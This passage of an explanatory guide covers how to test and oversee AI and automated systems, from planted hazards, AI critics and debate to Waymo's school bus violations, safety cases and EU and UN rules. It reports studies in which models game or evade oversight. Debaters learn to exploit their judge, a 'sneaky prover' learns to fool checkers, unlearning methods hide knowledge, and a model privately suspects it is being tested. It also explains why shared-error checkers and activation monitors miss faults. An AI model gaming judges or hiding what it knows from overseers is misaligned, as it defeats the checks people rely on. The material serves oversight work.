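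If the computer makes two bookings from four different random times, one lies inside the other in a third of cases. Ten random pairs would all miss an error that appears only in those cases (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, of the time. Other errors are much harder to find this way. If a program crashes only when a width is exactly zero, 1,000 tests with random whole-number widths between zero and a million have about a 0.1% chance of finding the crash, so testers should always add extreme values by hand.

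A property can also be too weak. A function that closed the corridor all day would satisfy the property above, so testers also need to check that the corridor stays open when nobody has booked it.

Withheld tests lose their value if developers keep using them to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of a system each handle 90% of cases correctly, and developers try all of them on the same 100 withheld tests. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The best of the 20 scores will on average be almost 6 points too high, so the chosen version would seem about 96% reliable. A final check needs tests that weren't used to choose the version.

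### Simulation with hazards varied on purpose

A test of a robot or a car has to include its surroundings. In a simulator, testers can change one hazard and leave everything else the same. For example, they can have a robot deliver the box once beside an empty cup and once beside a full one. If it uses spot A both times, it is ignoring what is in the cup, however careful its movements look. If it uses spot B both times, it is safe but may be overcautious.

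Some hazards arise only from a combination of conditions, as Waymo's 2025 school bus fault did. Suppose testers vary ten conditions with two settings each, such as whether the stop arm is out and whether other cars are passing the bus. Testing every combination would take 1,024 scenes, but six well-chosen scenes can cover all four combinations of settings for every pair of conditions. These six would expose any fault that a particular pair of settings always triggers, but might miss one that requires three settings.

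The simulator's designers decide which hazards it includes, so a clean result gives no evidence about hazards they left out. An assessor can rerun real incidents and near misses in the simulator to see whether it reproduces them. If it doesn't, its reassuring results on other scenes deserve less weight.

### Critiques written by AI

No test can fully decide whether a medical recommendation or an intelligence report is sound, so a person has to judge it. AI systems can help by pointing out possible errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that such critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the AI systems sometimes invent problems.

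OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, is an early example. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just found it. OpenAI then used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. CriticGPT caught more bugs than the reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

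The 63% measures what raters preferred, so a convincing critique of a nonexistent bug could raise it. The inserted bugs provide a more independent measure because the researchers knew where they were. An assessor who wants to use a critic can plant hazards in the same way and compare how many reviewers approve with and without the critic's help.

### Debate, and help that makes judgment worse

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. The researchers hoped an honest debater could expose the other's errors. If one debater says there is a spoon in the microwave, the judge can check by looking. Debate can't help if neither debater knows about the spoon, and it may not help if the judge has no way to check.

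*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large study with human judges. It involved 507 people and ten scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person first chose between two statements. In the main experiment, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again. About half the people began with a false general belief about the subject.

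Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which was assigned to argue for the wrong statement half of the time. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Hearing both sides therefore seems to have corrected some false beliefs. But the debate percentages correspond to a group of only 92 people, so the final 57.6% has a rough 95% interval of 47% to 68%. Because that interval includes 50%, the study shows that people improved but not that they became reliably more accurate than guessing.

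Combining several people's votes worked better, and accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When people instead discussed the debate in groups, the discussion itself added nothing. Reviewers should probably record their own verdicts before talking to each other.

Weaker AI judges had mixed results. When the researchers gave them no prior beliefs, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. However, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, AI judges with assigned human personas reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Which kind of judge benefits more seems to depend on the model and the subject.

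In their review of earlier experiments, Carro and colleagues report that debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without such an advantage, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered on their own. Developers have also begun to use debate in training. In one 2026 experiment, this reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback, but in another, the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

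Some forms of help leave people less accurate than if they had accepted the AI's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four hard questions each, on subjects such as contract law and medicine. People could question an early OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, and knew that it was usually but not always right. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was correct for exactly three of the four. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all of its answers.

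The model was wrong in 192 cases, one per person. People ended up with the right answer in 72 of them, so they failed to reject 62.5% of its errors. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had changed its answer and argued for the correct one, so the person had not really caught the error. People also failed to accept about 100 of the model's 576 correct answers, so they lost more right answers than they gained by correcting its errors.

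Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better when the model was wrong, but the overall improvement was too small to be conclusive. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A reviewer's statement that they "looked it up" is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct.

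Overall accuracy can also make a useful reviewer look worse than no review at all. If 1% of actions are dangerous, approving everything is 99% accurate, while a reviewer who catches half of the dangerous actions but wrongly rejects 2% of the safe ones is about 97.5% accurate. An assessor should compare assisted and unassisted reviewers on missed dangerous actions and false alarms separately.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

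Another approach changes the work before anyone reviews it. In *prover-verifier* training, which Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested on grade-school math problems in 2024, a strong model learns to write solutions that a much weaker model can check. Each round has three steps:

1. A small *verifier* learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A *helpful prover* learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
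3. A *sneaky prover* learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, which become training examples for the next verifier.

The researchers started from a problem similar to the one Wen and colleagues found. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. Over the rounds of prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but the model's answers were correct less often than with training for correct answers alone.

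People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same process produced a model better at fooling them. The method also needs correct answers for training, so it suits tasks where developers have many solved examples and want people to be able to check new ones. It is less useful for hazards that nobody can label.

### When the checker shares the system's blind spots

It is cheap to have one AI model check another, but two models that make the same mistakes will approve the same hazards. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If two models accept a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, they both accept

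*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models accept exactly the same false claims. In the table, the first model accepts 20% of false claims. The correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured.

| False claims the second model accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
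|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26, for models from different families | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36, for models from the same family | 9.8% |
| 10% | 0.36, for models from the same family | 6.3% |

If the two models' errors were unrelated, the checker would miss a fifth of the first model's mistakes. At an error correlation of 0.36, it misses almost half. Using a checker from a different model family helps a little, but halving the checker's error rate helps more.

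The measurements used probes that read the internal activity of 15 open models on five sets of factual claims. With one type of probe, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type, the order reversed (8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families). An assessor should therefore choose a checker for its measured accuracy on the hazard in question, and not assume that a different developer's model will be independent.

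These figures may understate the problem, because the two models judged fixed claims rather than each other's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models also make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Correlated errors reduce the benefit of adding more checkers. Gorbett and colleagues cite a panel of nine leading models that was equivalent to only about two independent votes.

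Discussion between similar models can make their judgments worse. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, most clearly with seven judges.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about two opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. An assessor could similarly ask whether a plan is safe and, separately, whether it is dangerous. But if neither model has information about the spoon in the microwave, both will consistently rate the plan as safe, and this check will miss their error because there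 is no contradiction to find.

A model can still help check its own conversations if it is asked a different question from the one it was answering. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude reports signs of misuse by its users after each response. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with false alarms in 1% of the others. It also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. But the 78% measures agreement with another AI system, so it doesn't account for misuse that both missed.

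### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called *activations*. Overseers can examine these instead of relying on how the model presents its work, but they need a tool to interpret the numbers, and the tool can be wrong.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model. One describes an activation in text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards closer reconstructions. The finished tools recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

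Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version had sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The method's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. They also used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Good behavior in such a test is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use.

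The descriptions can contain false details. When the text is about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The reward depends only on the reconstruction, not directly on whether the description is true. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighboring words are more reliable, and the researchers confirmed their main findings by other methods.

Evidence from inside a model can also contradict its reassuring behavior. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge instead, so a tester who only asked the model questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

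One argument for tools that read a model's internal activity is that a deceptive model could easily fake its answers but not its "thoughts". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once accepted this argument but rejects it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* because these tools have fundamental problems of their own. The probe that failed on Wen and colleagues' misleading programs is one example of a promising detector breaking down.

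Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the current tools of Anthropic's interpretability team are becoming more urgently needed because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text as the basis for monitoring models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

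An assessor can therefore treat an alarming reading as a reason to investigate, but should not conclude from the absence of one that the behavior is safe. Even a perfect reading would reveal only what the model represents, so if no camera or sensor has detected the water in the cup, the activations will contain no information about it.

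## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

Planted hazards, credential tests and simulations each provide evidence on a narrow question. Before a system goes into use, someone has to combine that evidence into a *safety case*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

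A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments that connect the two. For the robot that delivers boxes, the claim might be that it does not place a box beside a full cup. The evidence might be 600 simulated deliveries in which it never did. The argument has to give a reason to expect the same behavior in a real kitchen, for example that the camera recognizes full cups as well there as in simulation. The argument usually deserves the most scrutiny, because the robot could get the same 600 results in simulation even if its real camera couldn't see water.

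UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) is the current edition of UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case that covers nearly everything relevant to safety, and a *hazard log* listing the known hazards and what the company has done about each. The standard sets no maximum crash rate. According to UL, assessments emphasize whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed.

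A well-formed case can still be wrong, and its reviewers, like any other overseers, can mistakenly approve it. One safeguard is to write down what evidence would defeat each claim.

### Hazards when nothing has broken

ISO 21448, published as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), covers hazards that arise even though no component has failed. It attributes them to an inadequate specification or inadequate system performance. For example, the specification may not define what a car should do when it seems to be blocking a school bus that has its stop arm out, or the system may be unable to recognize the bus's lights from a side street.

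The standard also separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. Developers reduce the known ones by changing the design, and look for the unknown ones through testing and post-release monitoring. Engineers may know about a hazard that a remote assistant can't see, and they can then control it. If they don't know about it either, it won't be in the hazard log.

A hazard analysis can start from the harm and work backward. Suppose a car hits a child getting off a school bus. This could happen if the car passes the stopped bus. The analyst then lists what could make the car pass it, starting with the causes already reported: a wrong priority in the software, a blocked view and a wrong answer from a remote assistant. The list should also include causes nobody has reported yet, such as a broken stop arm or a replacement bus with unusual lights. Each cause needs a control and a test of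 that control.

### One claim about school buses

A useful claim includes a place, a software version and a number. An invented example is "In Austin, with the current release, the robotaxi illegally passes a loading school bus in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters." The table divides this claim into parts.

| Part of the claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
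| The car recognizes a loading bus | Tests from many angles, in rain, in the dark and with other vehicles in the way | A common view in which it often misses the signals |
| It stays stopped | Simulations that combine a loading bus with other reasons to move | Another feature that can override the stop arm |
| Remote assistants don't wrongly clear it to go | Planted videos during normal shifts | An error rate too high for the target |
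| The company learns of violations | A match between its own records and the school buses' cameras | A violation that only the cameras caught |
| The company understands past violations | A simulator that reproduces them with the old software but not the new | An incident that the explanation doesn't fit |

Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* raises an objection that belongs in the last row. Waymo's recall report describes cars that yielded to a bus and then moved again too early, but Koopman writes that in many of the videos the cars never visibly stopped or even slowed down. If so, Waymo's explanation is incomplete, and a fix based on it may be too. Waymo has logs that could settle whether the cars yielded.

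The third row shows how the miss rate from planted hazards affects the decision. Suppose the car asks a remote assistant for help in 2% of its encounters with loading buses, and assistants wrongly clear it to proceed in 5% of those. That alone produces 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 violations per encounter, or 10 per 10,000, which is ten times the target. Even if the car made no mistakes of its own, the assistants' error rate would have to be below 0.5% to meet the target. It might be easier to change the design so that an assistant's answer can't override a stop arm the car has detected.

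### How much driving it takes to rule out rare harm

If a harmful event has a small probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

After *n* trials without an event, an assessor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, because at a rate of 3/*n* the chance of seeing no events would be about 5%.

| What the assessor wants to show | Trials needed without a single event |
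|---|---|
| Remote assistants wrongly clear fewer than 0.5% of buses | 600 planted videos |
| The car passes fewer than 1 in 10,000 loading buses | 30,000 encounters |
| Fewer than one death per 100 million miles | 300 million miles |

One death would raise the last figure to about 474 million miles.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to automated cars. Americans' driving then led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that automated cars were as safe would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

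Large fleets have since driven enough to answer some of these questions. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer. This implies about 58 such crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. Even allowing for chance in Waymo's small count, the reduction would be at least about 87% if the human benchmark is right. These figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't establish a death rate.

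The 3/*n* rule also assumes that someone would have noticed every event. If a company's monitoring catches only half of its school bus violations, a clean record supports a limit of 6/*n*. When a hazard is hidden, monitoring may catch far fewer than half of the events.

Finally, the trials must all have tested the same system, and a software update changes the system. Waymo's August 2025 release was in wide use for about seven weeks before the company began to install the fix. In that time, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would cover 28 million miles. Even if no one died, those miles would show only that the release causes fewer than about 11 deaths per 100 million miles.

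Earlier miles still provide some evidence, since an update leaves much of the software unchanged. An assessor might give 240 million earlier miles a quarter weight and add the equivalent of 60 million to the 28 million, which lowers the limit to about 3.4 deaths per 100 million miles. But the right weight depends on what changed, and it was close to zero for the fault that the August release introduced.

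Targeted tests are more practical to repeat for every release. A company can run 30,000 simulated encounters with school buses far sooner than it can drive 300 million miles, although the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

### The dispute over when to stop operating

Waymo and Koopman disagree about what a company should do when its cars repeatedly break a clear safety rule. Waymo declined the Austin school district's request to pause during school bus hours. In a reply that Koopman quotes, the company cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries. It also said its performance around school buses had improved since a software update.

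The best argument for Waymo is that a pause could injure more people than it protects. In Austin, Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. If a pause shifted a million miles of travel to human drivers, it would cause about 2.7 more injury crashes. Suppose it prevented 24 illegal passings of school buses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a child. That would prevent 0.024 collisions on average. With these numbers, the pause is worthwhile only if hitting a child is more than about 110 times as bad as an average injury crash. Human drivers also illegally pass school buses, so a pause wouldn't eliminate that danger.

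The million miles and the 1 in 1,000 chance are invented. The crash rates are Waymo's averages over all hours. Human crash rates tend to be higher late at night, so a daytime pause would probably lead to fewer extra crashes than estimated here.

Koopman, who helped write UL 4600, applies a different standard, which is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe in any specific situation as a careful and competent human driver would be. A person can't contest a ticket for passing a school bus by pointing to years of good driving, and he sees no reason to treat a company differently. He also argues that Waymo's failed fixes make its assurances hard to rely on, and that the company is gambling with the safety of other people's children.

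Koopman's proposal would let the cars stay on the road but exclude loading school buses from their *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a developer intends an automated car to operate. The exclusion would last until Waymo could show that it had solved the problem. To comply, Waymo could avoid published bus stops at their scheduled times, use the district's bus-tracking app, treat every stopped school bus as loading, or put safety drivers in the cars.

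The weakest part of Koopman's case is his estimate that Waymo's cars commit perhaps ten times as many school bus violations as human drivers. He compares 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars, with roughly 1 per 100 for human drivers. But a robotaxi on the road all day encounters more school buses than a private car that is mostly parked. If it encounters ten times as many, the two rates per encounter are about the same.

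His proposal doesn't depend on that estimate. Treating every stopped school bus as loading would add some waiting time but wouldn't eliminate a million miles of service, so Waymo's overall crash record isn't a reason to reject it. It would probably also have prevented the January violation in Austin, because the car had already stopped and wouldn't have needed to ask whether the signals were active. A broad pause is harder to justify unless the narrower measures fail.

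In his article on the NTSB investigation, Koopman asks what criteria should determine when a company stands down. It is best to set these before release, when nobody has a record to defend. Suppose the target is fewer than 1 violation per 10,000 encounters with loading buses, and the fleet has 5,000 such encounters a month. At the target rate, three or more violations in a month would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time. The company could commit to restricting service after the third violation in a month.

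### What the law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

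These duties don't apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses such as employment and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendment also weakened a separate duty on staff training, so companies must now support their employees' AI literacy but don't have to guarantee a particular level.

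Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee an AI system effectively, but it doesn't specify an error rate or require a test with planted hazards. A company could point to a stop button, a training course and a warning about automation bias without knowing how many hazards its reviewers miss. Even the rule that at least two people must check a biometric match doesn't limit how often they may be wrong.

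The AI Act largely leaves cars to separate vehicle legislation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is in force, covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. It allows a remote operator to confirm a maneuver that a stationary car proposes, but not to drive the car. Its definition of operational safety covers hazards that arise without a system fault, including foreseeable errors by passengers and other road users, but doesn't mention errors by remote operators.

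A broader United Nations regulation is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved it and that it would probably enter into force in about a month. But a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, still describes it as a draft, Regulation No. 185. It becomes binding only if no more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months.

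Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a UN regulation that would require manufacturers to show, in a safety case that an authority reviews, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They would also have to monitor it after release. A parallel text for countries such as the United States and China is a non-binding template. As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems.

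The UN approach comes closer to requiring proof, but it is vague about remote assistants. According to a proposal summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the UN text mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that human-factors experts warned the UN's working group in 2021 not to assume remote handling is a viable backup. They recommended a safety case for each specific use.

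If a car's safety depends on a remote assistant's answers, a strict authority could ask for evidence that those answers are reliable, while a lenient one might ask only that an assistant be available. In either case, an assessor can ask for the measured error rate of the answers.

### Findings that should block deployment

Some findings block only part of a deployment, such as driving near school buses, and the rest can go ahead if the company can enforce the restriction. Any of these should be enough to withhold approval for the situations it affects:

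- A hazard could kill or seriously injure someone, and the only control is a reviewer whose miss rate nobody has measured.
- The upper end of the interval for that miss rate is higher than the safety case allows.
- Training has made dangerous errors harder for reviewers to recognize, and no other check reliably catches them.
- The system can do irreversible damage with a permission that its task doesn't require.
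- A serious violation has recurred after a fix, or doesn't fit the company's explanation of the cause.
- The main evidence comes from an earlier version, and nobody has tested how the update affects the hazard.
- The system has no safe response when a sensor fails, an overseer doesn't answer or no permitted action remains.
- Nobody has decided in advance which events would restrict or stop the service, or nobody has the authority to do it.
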